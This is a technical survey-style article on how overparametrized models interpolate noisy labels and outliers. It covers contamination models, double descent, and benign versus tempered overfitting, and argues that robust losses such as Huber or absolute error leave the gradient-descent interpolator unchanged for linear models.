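# Interpolation of noisy labels and outliers, and the effect of robust losses on overparametrized models

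## Interpolation, contaminated data and robust losses

In machine learning and statistics, a model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. A model can do this once it has enough adjustable parameters, and large neural networks often do. Real training sets contain mistakes, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" or a house price with an extra zero, and a model that interpolates reproduces them. For small models, statisticians have long dealt with bad data by replacing the usual measure of error with a robust loss, which is designed to limit the influence of a minority of corrupted examples on the fit. It is much less clear whether robust losses also work for models that can interpolate, or whether such models need them.

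In supervised learning, a training set consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and each y is a label. In regression the label is a number, also called the response, and in classification it is one of K classes. Training picks a function f from some family by making the average loss over these pairs small, where the loss measures the mismatch between the prediction f(x) and the label y. The test error is the error of the chosen f on new examples.

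### Contaminated training data, clean test data

A training set is contaminated when some of its examples do not come from the distribution one wants to learn. Researchers usually study contamination by corrupting part of a training set, training on the result, and measuring the clean test error, which is the error on new examples with correct labels and no outliers. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026) follows this design for regression.

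Testing on data with the same faults as the training data is tempting, because often no other data exist. It yields a different number. Suppose that labels flip at random with probability η, to each of the K − 1 wrong classes equally often, and that a classifier has clean error e. A correct prediction disagrees with the noisy label with probability η, and a wrong prediction disagrees with probability 1 − η/(K − 1). Hence

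noisy error = η + e · (1 − ηK/(K − 1)).

With ten classes and η = 0.4, a perfect classifier has a noisy error of 40%, and a classifier with a clean error of 5% has a noisy error of about 42.8%. Both look poor when measured on noisy labels, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to about 2.8.

At this noise level the two errors still rank classifiers in the same order. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves more generally that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest accuracy on clean ones, provided that the noise depends only on the true class and the true label remains the most frequent one within each class. The agreement fails once a wrong label becomes more frequent than the true one. In *TrustNet* (2020), as the noise level in training rose, networks' accuracy on clean test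 labels fell almost linearly, while their accuracy on noisy test labels fell and then rose again. At high noise levels some wrong labels outnumbered the right ones, so a network could score well by reproducing the most common mistake.

Label noise is contamination in classification, where some training labels name the wrong class. The noise just described, with all wrong classes equally likely, is symmetric. In class-dependent, or asymmetric, noise, the probability of an error depends on the true class. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, produce it by flipping labels between particular pairs of classes. In both kinds, the probability of an error doesn't depend on the individual example beyond its class. However, according to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), hard, ambiguous or degraded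 inputs are naturally more likely to receive wrong labels. Noise whose rate varies with the input is called instance-dependent.

Human label noise is of this last sort, and no formula generates it. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each of these standard datasets has 50,000 small training photographs, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each CIFAR-10 image received three new labels. Experimenters can train on any one of the three, on an aggregate of them, or on a deliberately bad set that uses a wrong label wherever a worker gave one. The original labels serve as the clean reference.

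In regression, the corrupted examples are outliers of two kinds. Y-contamination shifts the response far from the rest, as when a clerk adds a zero to a house price. X-contamination shifts the inputs but not the response, as when the clerk adds the zero to the floor area. Outliers in the inputs often cause more trouble, for a reason that follows from the form of the losses.

A single model covers all these cases if one is willing to be vague about the corruption. The statistician Peter Huber proposed it in 1964. Training examples come from the mixture

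(1 − r)P + rQ,

where P is the distribution one wants to learn, Q is any distribution whatever, and r is the fraction of contamination. Symmetric label noise at rate η is the special case in which r = η and Q keeps the inputs of P but draws a wrong label. In the strict version each example comes from Q with probability r, so the number of corrupted examples varies from one sample to the next. Experimenters commonly corrupt a fixed share instead, and *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) treats this as a variant that merely removes the fluctuation in the count.

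*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, calls the model with arbitrary Q quite pessimistic, because when r is constant, no method is guaranteed to approach the truth, however many examples it receives. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) restates a contrasting result for linear regression. If the contamination affects only the noise in the responses, an estimator can still converge to the true coefficients even when r is close to 1.

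### Models that fit every example

A model is overparametrized if it has enough free parameters to fit any labels on the training set exactly. For a single output, this takes roughly one parameter per training example. When there are several classes, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) multiply that count by the number of outputs in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. By this estimate, ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, may require about 10⁹ parameters, so a network can have more parameters than training examples without being overparametrized.

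An overparametrized model can interpolate, which in regression means f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example and in classification means zero training error. This definition does not constrain the model's behaviour between the training points. Nikolaou (2026) observes in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that good and bad interpolators both have zero training error, so they cannot be distinguished on the training set.

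Linear regression shows the freedom most clearly. Put the n inputs into a matrix X with n rows and p columns, one column per coefficient, and the responses into a vector y. Interpolation then requires a coefficient vector β with Xβ = y, which is n equations in p unknowns. If p > n and the rows of X are linearly independent, infinitely many solutions exist. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and it has a closed form:

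β̂ = X⁺y, where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse, which a non-square matrix does not have. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and response 5. The coefficient vectors (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit it exactly, as does every other point on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. The formula gives (1, 2), which has length about 2.24, compared with 5 for (5, 0).

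One reason to choose the minimum-norm interpolator is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds it when minimising squared error from a starting point of zero. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply. With squared error, each step adds a combination of the rows of X to β, so β is always a combination of those rows, and the only interpolating solution of that form is the shortest one. Statisticians also call the method "ridgeless" least squares, because it is the limit of ridge regression, which penalises long coefficient vectors, as the penalty shrinks to zero.

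Textbooks used to describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because models with too few parameters underfit and models with too many fit the noise. Belkin and colleagues extended this curve to models with more parameters than training examples. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 handwritten digits using a two-layer network with fixed random weights in the first layer. They minimized squared error and chose the minimum-norm solution when there were several minimizers. As they added parameters, the test error fell, rose to a peak where the number of parameters equalled the number of training examples, and then fell again to below its earlier minimum, a pattern they named double descent.

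Their explanation is based on the length, or norm, of the coefficient vector. At the peak, the model has just enough parameters to pass through the data, so there is essentially one solution, and it may need very large coefficients that make the fitted curve swing widely between training points. Adding parameters allows more interpolating solutions, and the smallest norm among them decreases. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the (rescaled) norm dropped from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better.

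### Losses and the influence of one example

The residual u = y − f(x) is the difference between a response y and the model's prediction f(x). Many regression methods choose the parameters that minimise the sum of ρ(u) over the training set for some loss function ρ, and statisticians call the result an M-estimator. The derivative ψ = ρ′ measures how strongly an example with residual u influences the fit. In their review of the classical methods, *Robust Linear Regression*, Yu, Yao and Bai (2014) call ψ the influence function. Four losses recur throughout the subject.

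| Loss | ρ(u) | Influence function ψ(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | u²/2 | u |
| Absolute error | \|u\| | +1 if u > 0, −1 if u < 0 |
| Huber loss | u²/2 if \|u\| ≤ δ; δ\|u\| − δ²/2 otherwise | u, cut off at −δ and δ |
| Tukey's biweight | (k²/6)(1 − [1 − (u/k)²]³) if \|u\| ≤ k; k²/6 otherwise | u(1 − (u/k)²)² if \|u\| ≤ k; 0 otherwise |

Under squared error, an example's influence on the fit grows in proportion to its residual, without limit. Absolute error gives every example the same influence, whatever its residual. The Huber loss behaves like squared error for small residuals and like absolute error for large ones. Under Tukey's biweight, influence rises with the residual at first, then declines, and is zero for residuals of size k or more.

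Robust losses give less precise estimates than least squares when the errors are Gaussian and there are no outliers. An estimator's efficiency is its precision relative to least squares on such data. Absolute error has an efficiency of only 64%, so it needs roughly 100 observations to match what least squares achieves with 64. The Huber loss and the biweight both reach about 95% at their customary settings, δ = 1.345 and k = 4.685 respectively, with residuals divided by an estimate of their typical size.

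A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class. Let p_y be the probability it gives to the label in the training set, whether that label is right or wrong. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y. Mean absolute error (MAE), applied to classification, sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The labelled class contributes 1 − p_y and the other classes together contribute the same amount, so the sum is 2(1 − p_y). Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, drop the constant factor and use 1 − p_y. When p_y is 0.01, cross-entropy is about 4.6 and this form of MAE is 0.99. When p_y is 0.0001, cross-entropy doubles to about 9.2, while MAE rises only to 0.9999.

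### Why a robust loss works in a small model

Suppose a model that can only predict one constant c is fitted to five observations, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 101. Squared error gives the mean, c = 21, which is not close to any of the observations. At that value, the four ordinary observations each pull the prediction down with strength 20 and the outlier pulls it up with strength 80, which balances. Absolute error gives the median, c = 1. At any constant between 1 and 101, four observations pull down and one pulls up, all with equal strength, so the loss is lowest at c = 1. If the outlier were 1,001, the mean would rise to 201 and the median would still be 1.

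The other two losses give estimates near the median. With δ = 1.345 and unscaled residuals, the Huber loss gives about 1.34 because the outlier still pulls the estimate by a capped amount. The biweight loss with k = 4.685 gives exactly 1, but it has a second, shallower minimum at 101, and a search that starts there will not move.

The breakdown point measures this kind of protection as the smallest fraction of examples whose replacement with arbitrary values can push the estimate beyond any bound. For the mean of n observations it is 1/n, because replacing one observation is enough. For the median it is about one half; with five observations, one would have to replace three. (Some authors quote the largest fraction that an estimator withstands, which gives 0 for the mean.) Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that when estimating a single central value,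 the breakdown point is one half for any symmetric loss whose influence function is bounded and never decreases, such as absolute error or the Huber loss.

The guarantee no longer holds once the model has inputs. In linear regression, an example affects the coefficients in proportion to ψ(u) times its input x, so bounding ψ does not limit the effect of a very large x. Suppose four points lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth, corrupted point sits at x = 1,000 with y = 0. Fitting a line through the origin with absolute error then gives a slope of 0, because the fifth point's input of 1,000 exceeds the other four inputs' sum of 10. Yu and colleagues put the breakdown point of absolute-error regression at 1/n, no better than that of least squares. Some regression methods do reach about one half. Least trimmed squares, for example, minimizes the sum of only the smaller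 half or so of the squared residuals, but this greatly reduces its statistical efficiency.

Even where robust losses succeed, they do so because the model has too few parameters to fit every observation. One constant cannot equal both 1 and 101, so the fit must leave a residual somewhere, and the loss determines where. An overparametrized model can fit all five observations exactly, including the 101. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that a robust loss cannot cure overfitting in such models. Werner has compared least-squares interpolation with robust methods in simulations. The first question is whether fitting the corrupted examples harms predictions on clean data, and the second is whether a robust loss prevents any such harm.

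## Theory: when a model can fit wrong labels and still predict well

Interpolators differ in how far the influence of a wrong label spreads. In some models, a wrong label changes the prediction at the mislabelled input and almost nowhere else, while in others it spoils the predictions for every similar input, or for inputs far away. New inputs almost never exactly match training inputs, so the clean test error depends on this spread and hardly at all on the wrong fit at the training point.

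### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their test error as the training set grows. Let E(n) be a method's expected test error after training on n random examples, and let E* be the lowest test error any predictor could reach. Both are measured on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, including its noise.

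| Overfitting | Regression (mean squared error) | Classification (error rate, K equally common classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | E(n) → E* | E(n) → E* |
| Tempered | E(n) → a finite value above E* | E(n) → a value between E* and 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | E(n) → ∞ | E(n) → 1 − 1/K |

Random guessing among K classes has error 1 − 1/K. The definitions describe the limit of infinite sample size, so a method can predict well at realistic sample sizes and still count as catastrophic.

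Interpolating noisy measurements taken along a line can be tempered, catastrophic or benign, depending on the method. Joining neighbouring points with straight segments is tempered, because each bad point distorts the curve only between its two neighbours. Fitting a single polynomial through all n points is catastrophic, because its swings between the points grow with n. Nadaraya–Watson smoothing can be benign. It predicts a weighted average of all the responses, with weights that grow without bound as the new input approaches a training input. For a suitable choice of these weights, the curve follows the general trend except in a thin spike at each training point.

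### The nearest-neighbour rule

The simplest tempered interpolator is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the label of the closest training input. It interpolates because every training input is its own nearest neighbour. Suppose there are two classes and noise flips each training and test label with probability 0.2. In a large training set, the nearest neighbour of a new input is very close to it and, except near a class boundary, has the same true class. The prediction is then wrong exactly when noise has flipped the neighbour's label, so the rule errs on about 20% of clean test points. It disagrees with a noisy test label when noise has flipped exactly one of the two labels, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For a general flip rate p, this probability is 2p(1 − p), a limit that *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai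 and Shamir, 2024) credits to Cover and Hart (1967).

More data does not help, because a training set ten times as large contains ten times as many wrong labels, each of which determines the prediction in a region about a tenth as large. The limit of 32% is tempered because it lies between the error rates of the best possible classifier (20%) and a coin flip (50%), all measured against noisy test labels.

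A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours reduces the error, because the prediction is wrong only when at least two of them carry wrong labels, which happens 10.4% of the time. With five neighbours the error is 5.8%. Some error remains for any fixed number of neighbours, but Mallinar and colleagues list the rule as benign when the number grows like log n. A voting rule does not interpolate, however, since the neighbours can outvote a training point's own label. A benign interpolator has to average over many labels at new inputs and still reproduce each training label at its own input.

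### Storing noise without expressing it

Nikolaou built an example of this in which one can calculate every error exactly. Each input consists of a number Z from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits that have nothing to do with the label. The true class is 1 if Z is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Noise flips the label with probability 0.2 when Z is even and 0.1 when Z is odd, so the best possible classifier has an error of 15%. Five learners trained on 4,096 examples all reached a training error of 0.001. The training error is not zero because a sample this size contains about 16 pairs of identical inputs, and no classifier can fit the few pairs whose labels conflict. The largest excess risk among the five learners was more than a hundred times the smallest.

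| Learner | Excess risk | Expressed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.064 | 0.406 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.125 | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.131 | 0.660 |

Nikolaou explains the differences by separating two quantities. One is storage, the information that the trained model holds about its training labels beyond what the training inputs already reveal. Anyone who has an interpolator and the training inputs can recover every training label, so storage is the same for every interpolator. In the example it is 0.595 bits of noise per training label, or about 2,437 bits in all. A generalisation bound based on how much a model has memorised therefore cannot distinguish a good interpolator from a bad one.

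The expressed information V(x) at a new input x is the entropy of the learner's predictions at x when it is retrained many times on fresh samples. It is 0 bits if the predictions always agree and 1 bit if two classes come up equally often. Suppose there are two classes, noise flips labels at x with probability q, and the learner's most frequent prediction at x is right. If the learner departs from that prediction with probability π, the excess risk at x is exactly π(1 − 2q). If the most frequent prediction is wrong, the learner predicts the wrong class at x at least half the time, however stable its predictions are. Benign overfitting therefore requires the most frequent prediction to be right almost everywhere and V to vanish.

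For one nearest neighbour in a very large sample, π equals q. The formula then gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for even Z and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for odd Z, an average of 0.10. The measured excess risk is higher, at 0.125, because with only 4,096 examples and 16 irrelevant bits, the closest training input often has a different value of Z.

Memorize-and-smooth, which Nikolaou constructed for this purpose, stores the training set as a look-up table. For an input in the table, it returns the stored label, even if that label is wrong. For any other input, it returns the majority label among the training examples with the same Z. There are about 512 such examples, and at most about a fifth of them are mislabelled, so the majority label is practically never wrong. A new input matches a stored one less than 0.8% of the time, and these matches account for most of the rule's excess risk of 0.001.

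The construction is artificial because it depends on knowing that Z is the feature that matters, and because the proof that the rule is benign lets the number of irrelevant bits grow with the sample, fast enough that repeated inputs disappear. With the number of bits fixed at 16, a large enough sample would contain every possible input, and the table would supply most of the predictions, wrong labels included. The random forest came close to benign interpolation without such help. Each of its trees memorises noise, but averaging the trees removes most of the noise from predictions away from the training points. More data can move an interpolator further from the benign case. When Nikolaou trained a neural network with 512 hidden units to interpolate in the same example, its excess risk rose from 0.051 with 256 examples to 0.075 with 4,096.

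### Minimum-norm regression

In linear regression, the minimum-norm interpolator can store noise in much the same way without a look-up table. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) determined when it does. They assume independent examples whose response is a linear function of the inputs, with best coefficient vector β, plus an error. Whatever the inputs are, the error has mean zero, variance at least σ², and sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

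Their conditions concern the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of the inputs along its principal directions, and a direction is strong if its eigenvalue is large. The theorem requires that the inputs' components along these directions be independent and sub-Gaussian, and that the n training inputs remain linearly independent when any one direction is removed. A coefficient error in one direction adds to the squared prediction error in proportion to that direction's eigenvalue, so errors in weak directions add little.

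Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain, for practical purposes, after one sets aside the k strongest:

r(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining eigenvalues are N equal numbers, both ranks equal N. If one of them dominates the rest, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least bn, where b is a constant. This marks the boundary between strong and weak directions. If k* is at least a certain constant fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ,

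excess risk ≤ c‖β‖²λ₁ · max{√(r(0)/n), r(0)/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c · log(1/δ) · s² · (k*/n + n/R(k*)),

where c is a constant and s² measures the spread of the errors. The first term is the loss of signal and the second is the cost of fitting noise. The expected excess risk is also at least a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R(k*)), so up to constants the noise term cannot be improved.

For inputs scaled so that λ₁ = 1, overfitting is benign if r(0)/n, k*/n and n/R(k*) all go to zero as n grows. The first condition requires the total variance of the inputs to be small compared with n, and the second requires the number of strong directions to be small compared with n. The third requires the weak directions to greatly outnumber the training examples and to have variances that are not too unequal.

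Suppose there are 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001, the signal lies entirely in the strong ones, and n = 1,000. The total variance is 10 + 10 = 20, so the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Fitting all the noise then adds about 2% of the noise variance to the squared error, up to a constant.

The weak directions can absorb the noise because they are so many. Write N for their number and v for the variance of each. The weak parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about Nv. To fit an error ξ in one training response, the model can add ξ/(Nv) times the weak part of that input to its coefficients, which leaves the other training predictions almost unchanged. At a new input, the prediction changes by ξ/(Nv) times the inner product of two nearly perpendicular vectors, which has mean zero and variance Nv².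 Over n training examples with noise variance σ², the expected squared error is

nσ² · Nv² / (Nv)² = σ² · n/N.

This is the ratio n/R(k*) in the theorem. The strong directions also fit a little noise, about σ²k*/n, as in ordinary least squares with k* coefficients.

The shortest interpolator keeps the signal in the strong directions because fitting it with the weak ones would add more length. A strong coefficient of 1 adds 1 to the squared length, whereas reproducing its effect with the weak directions adds about n/(Nv), which is 1,000/10 = 100 in the example. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) requires that the inputs have few strong directions and satisfy Nv ≪ n ≪ N, which matches the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues.

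Each inequality can fail. If there are exactly n directions of equal variance, no extra directions are left to absorb the noise, and the excess risk stays above a constant. If there are far more than n directions of equal variance, the noise does little damage, but the minimum-norm solution retains only about n/p of the squared length of β, where p is the number of directions, so its predictions are close to zero. Having many parameters is therefore not enough, because some directions must also have much more variance than the rest.

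For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, the conditions are very restrictive. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues fall like 1/(kᵅ lnᵝ(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only when the exponents satisfy α = 1 and β > 1, so the eigenvalues must decay just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. Even if the original eigenvalues fall exponentially, adding a small, equal amount of variance in every direction suffices if the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

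Barzilai and Shamir also studied interpolators that minimise other norms. This matters in practice because optimisers such as Adam, a common substitute for plain gradient descent, favour solutions that are small in other norms. They assume inputs with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates and sub-Gaussian noise independent of the inputs. Under conditions similar to those above, they prove benign overfitting for every ℓp norm with p > 1, where the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coefficients. The result fails for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients. When each input coordinate takes only two values, plus or minus a constant, the excess risk can grow like σ² log n with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Earlier proofs that the p = 1 interpolator is benign relied on Gaussian inputs.

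### The number of input dimensions

The input dimension of a neural network often stays fixed as the sample grows. Kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on a very large set of features computed from the input, gives a first indication of how interpolation behaves in this setting. Mallinar and colleagues calculated the limit of its test error without any penalty on the coefficients, using an approximation from statistical physics that their simulations confirmed. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like a power law with exponent α > 1, the test error tends to ασ², so the excess risk is (α − 1)σ². For the Laplace kernel, a standard choice, the exponent is (d + 1)/d in d dimensions, so the excess risk is σ²/d. This equals the noise variance in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten. Overfitting is catastrophic for the smoother Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than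 any power law, although in higher dimensions its error begins to diverge only at larger sample sizes.

Kornowski and colleagues proved a similar transition for two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The correct label is always +1, and noise independently flips each training label to −1 with probability p. If gradient descent with very small steps continues to minimise the logistic loss after a network fits every training label, the network approaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, of a margin problem. This problem is to make the parameters as small as possible while keeping the output for every training example at least 1 on the side of its training label. In general, a KKT point need not be the best solution.

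With one input, uniform between 0 and 1, overfitting is tempered. For large samples, the clean error of every KKT point lies between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p. If the network reaches a local minimum of the margin problem, the clean error is proportional to p. At such a minimum, when a training point labelled −1 lies between two neighbours labelled +1, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at that point to +1 at each neighbour. The predicted label therefore switches halfway to each neighbour, as it does under the nearest-neighbour rule. The share of the interval near such points does not shrink as the sample grows.

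When inputs are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere, overfitting is benign. One theorem requires an input dimension at least on the order of m² times logarithmic factors, where m is the number of training examples. It also requires that p be below some constant and that the norm of the parameters not be much larger than that of the best solution to the margin problem. The clean error then falls exponentially with the dimension, and the width of the network doesn't matter. Another theorem applies to any KKT point but needs much stronger assumptions. The output weights must stay fixed, the dimension must be at least on the order of m⁴ times the fourth power of the width, and p must be at most on the order of one over the width squared.

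In both theorems, the network predicts well because of its bias terms, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted input. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the network can fit each wrong label with weights that barely affect its output on other inputs, while the biases push the output towards the majority label everywhere. Without bias terms, a two-unit network that fits even one wrong label has a clean error of at least one half.

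Kornowski and colleagues also trained networks in the range between the two cases, on 500 and 2,000 examples. As the dimension grew, the clean error fell gradually from roughly proportional to p towards zero, and this transition began well below the dimension that the theorems require. For p near one half, the error remained clearly above zero even in the highest dimension tested. Results with 50 units and with 3,000 were almost the same. All of this concerns a target whose true label is the same for every input. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, networks that interpolated noisy labels of real images showed tempered overfitting.

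In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study smooth interpolators in a fixed dimension d. A Sobolev space contains functions whose derivatives up to some order k have finite average p-th powers, where p is now a power, not a flip rate. The norm combines the sizes of these derivatives, so a function with a small norm is smooth. They prove that, for k between d/p and 1.5d/p, with high probability every interpolator whose norm is within a constant factor γ of the smallest possible has excess risk above a positive constant that does not depend on the sample size n. In three dimensions with p = 2, this range includes k = 2, which corresponds to functions with square-integrable second derivatives.

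The proof adds up the volume of regions around bad points, much as in the nearest-neighbour case. Some constant fraction of the n training points have labels well away from the best prediction and lie at a distance of order n^(−1/d) from the nearest other point. Because a smooth interpolator can't change value abruptly, its prediction around most of these points stays close to the bad label throughout a ball with a radius of the same order. Each ball has a volume of order 1/n, and there are of order n balls, so together they occupy a constant share of the space.

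The assumptions are mild. The inputs have a density bounded above and below on a bounded region, the labels are sub-Gaussian, their distribution changes continuously with the input, and the best predictor lies in the Sobolev space. At every input, the probability of a label that is clearly worse than the best prediction stays above some positive minimum. The loss can be the absolute residual raised to any power of at least one, which includes absolute and squared error. The bound weakens as γ grows, so it does not rule out spiky interpolators of the Nadaraya–Watson kind, whose norm is far from minimal.

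Whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic can depend on the measure of test error. In reviewing earlier work, Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Joshi, Vardi and Srebro that minimum-norm networks with a single input show tempered overfitting under absolute error but catastrophic overfitting under squared error. The results differ because squared error gives far more weight to rare, extreme predictions.

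### Corruptions that do not behave like random noise

All the theorems so far cover only random noise. Bartlett et al. and Barzilai and Shamir assume errors with mean zero, and Kornowski et al. assume labels are flipped independently at a single rate. Nikolaou, Mallinar et al. and Karhadkar et al. draw every example independently from one distribution.

Even under random noise, a benign method is optimal for the distribution that produced the training labels, including the wrong ones, and this may differ from the clean distribution. Suppose that noise turns 40% of the labels of class 0 into class 1 and leaves class 1 alone. By a formula in Nikolaou, the best classifier for the noisy labels predicts class 1 wherever the clean probability of class 1 exceeds 1/6, instead of 1/2. The lower threshold does no harm if every input has one definite class, but it causes errors where the classes overlap.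 One-sided outliers have a similar effect in regression. If a share r of the responses at every input is too high by M, the mean response is too high by rM, and a method that is benign for squared error converges to the raised curve.

Two papers from 2020 make no assumptions about the errors, which may be fixed, heavy-tailed or chosen by an adversary. *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ₂ interpolator* gives upper and lower bounds on the prediction error of the minimum-norm interpolator for Gaussian inputs. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer, in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, treat general norms. Their only condition on the inputs is a small-ball assumption, which keeps linear predictions from concentrating too closely around zero but allows heavy tails.

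The bound of Chinot and colleagues depends on the average noise level, the square root of the mean squared error in the training responses. They apply it to Gaussian inputs and to norms that favour sparse or otherwise simple coefficients. If the number of parameters exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, the root-mean-square prediction error is at most a constant times the average noise level. If 5% of the responses are off by 100 and the rest are exact, that level is 100 × √0.05, or about 22. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the outliers, and a larger sample with the same share of outliers does not reduce it.

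Chinot and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every estimator, whether or not it interpolates, so no other method can do much better against an adversary. Suppose the true coefficients are all zero and the adversary adds to each response the value that some other coefficient vector would predict. The resulting data are identical to clean data from that other vector, so every method must fail in at least one of the two cases.

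Whether the errors are related to the inputs explains the contrast with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. The estimate that noise in the weak directions adds σ²n/N to the prediction error requires only that the errors and inputs be unrelated. If someone chooses the errors without seeing the inputs, the errors also spread thinly over the weak directions, however large they are, and add n/N times their mean square to the prediction error. An adversary who knows the inputs can make the errors proportional to the inputs' component along one strong direction. The shortest interpolator then fits them with that direction's coefficient, as it would fit a signal, so they carry over to predictions on new inputs at full strength. All of these theorems assume uncorrupted training inputs, so none covers X-contamination.

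## Theory: why a robust loss leaves the interpolating solutions in place

How much a wrong label harms an interpolator depends on which interpolator training finds. A robust loss could help either by keeping the model from fitting the wrong labels or by leading training to a better interpolator. Liu and colleagues give a short argument against the first possibility, and for linear models some algebra rules out the second as well, as long as training runs to the end without a penalty.

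### The argument from global minima

Liu and colleagues consider absolute error, the classical choice when a minority of labels is wrong. They reject it because "all global solutions are still given by" models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The argument has three premises:

- The loss on an example is zero when the prediction equals the label, and positive otherwise.
- The model has enough parameters to reach zero on all examples at once.
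- Training finds a global minimum of the total loss.

The total loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. If the trained model's total loss is zero, the model must therefore reproduce every label.

Suppose a linear model with three coefficients is trained on two examples. The first has inputs (1, 0, 1) and a correct response of 1. The second has inputs (0, 1, 1) and a response that should be 1 but was mistyped as 101. The coefficients (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) predict 1 for both examples, so they miss the outlier by 100. With unscaled residuals and the usual settings, the resulting loss is 5,000 for squared error (with a factor of 1/2), 133.6 for the Huber loss, 100 for absolute error and 3.66 for Tukey's biweight. The coefficients (−33, 67, 34) fit both responses exactly, so all four losses are zero. A robust loss reduces the penalty for missing the outlier, but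 this model, unlike a small one, can fit the outlier without increasing its error on the other example.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, consider linear models that can fit all their training data. They state that, for these models, the set of global minima is the same for every loss that approaches its minimum exactly when the prediction approaches the label. Their examples include the Huber loss and the truncated squared loss, which is squared error capped at a threshold.

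The three premises do not support the further claim by Liu and colleagues that fitting wrong labels inevitably leads to poor generalisation. Under the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues, the minimum-norm interpolator fits random noise and still predicts almost optimally. The premises also do not determine which of the many interpolating solutions training reaches, and training with a robust loss might conceivably reach a better one than training with squared error.

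### Gradient descent ends at the same interpolator

For linear models trained by gradient descent, it does not. Write uᵢ for the residual of example i and η for the step size. One step on the total loss changes the coefficients to

β + η · (ψ(u₁)x₁ + … + ψ(uₙ)xₙ).

The loss affects each training step only through the numbers ψ(uᵢ), so every step is a linear combination of the training inputs. If the coefficients start at zero, they therefore always have the form β = Xᵀa, where a contains one number per training example. If training ends at an interpolating solution, then XXᵀa = y, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. This gives the minimum-norm interpolator Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y for any ψ. In the example with the typing error, a is (−33, 67), and the coefficients are −33 · (1, 0, 1) + 67 · (0, 1, 1) = (−33, 67, 34) under squared error, Huber loss and absolute error.

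Gunasekar and colleagues show that the result also holds when training uses random subsets of the data and, if training starts at zero, for the usual forms of momentum. From any other starting point, plain gradient descent ends at the interpolator closest to that point. Other optimisers may reach other interpolators. Mirror descent methods, which measure distance between coefficient vectors differently, end at a point that depends on the distance measure and the start but not on the loss. For natural gradient descent, the endpoint depends even on the step size, so the loss may matter too.

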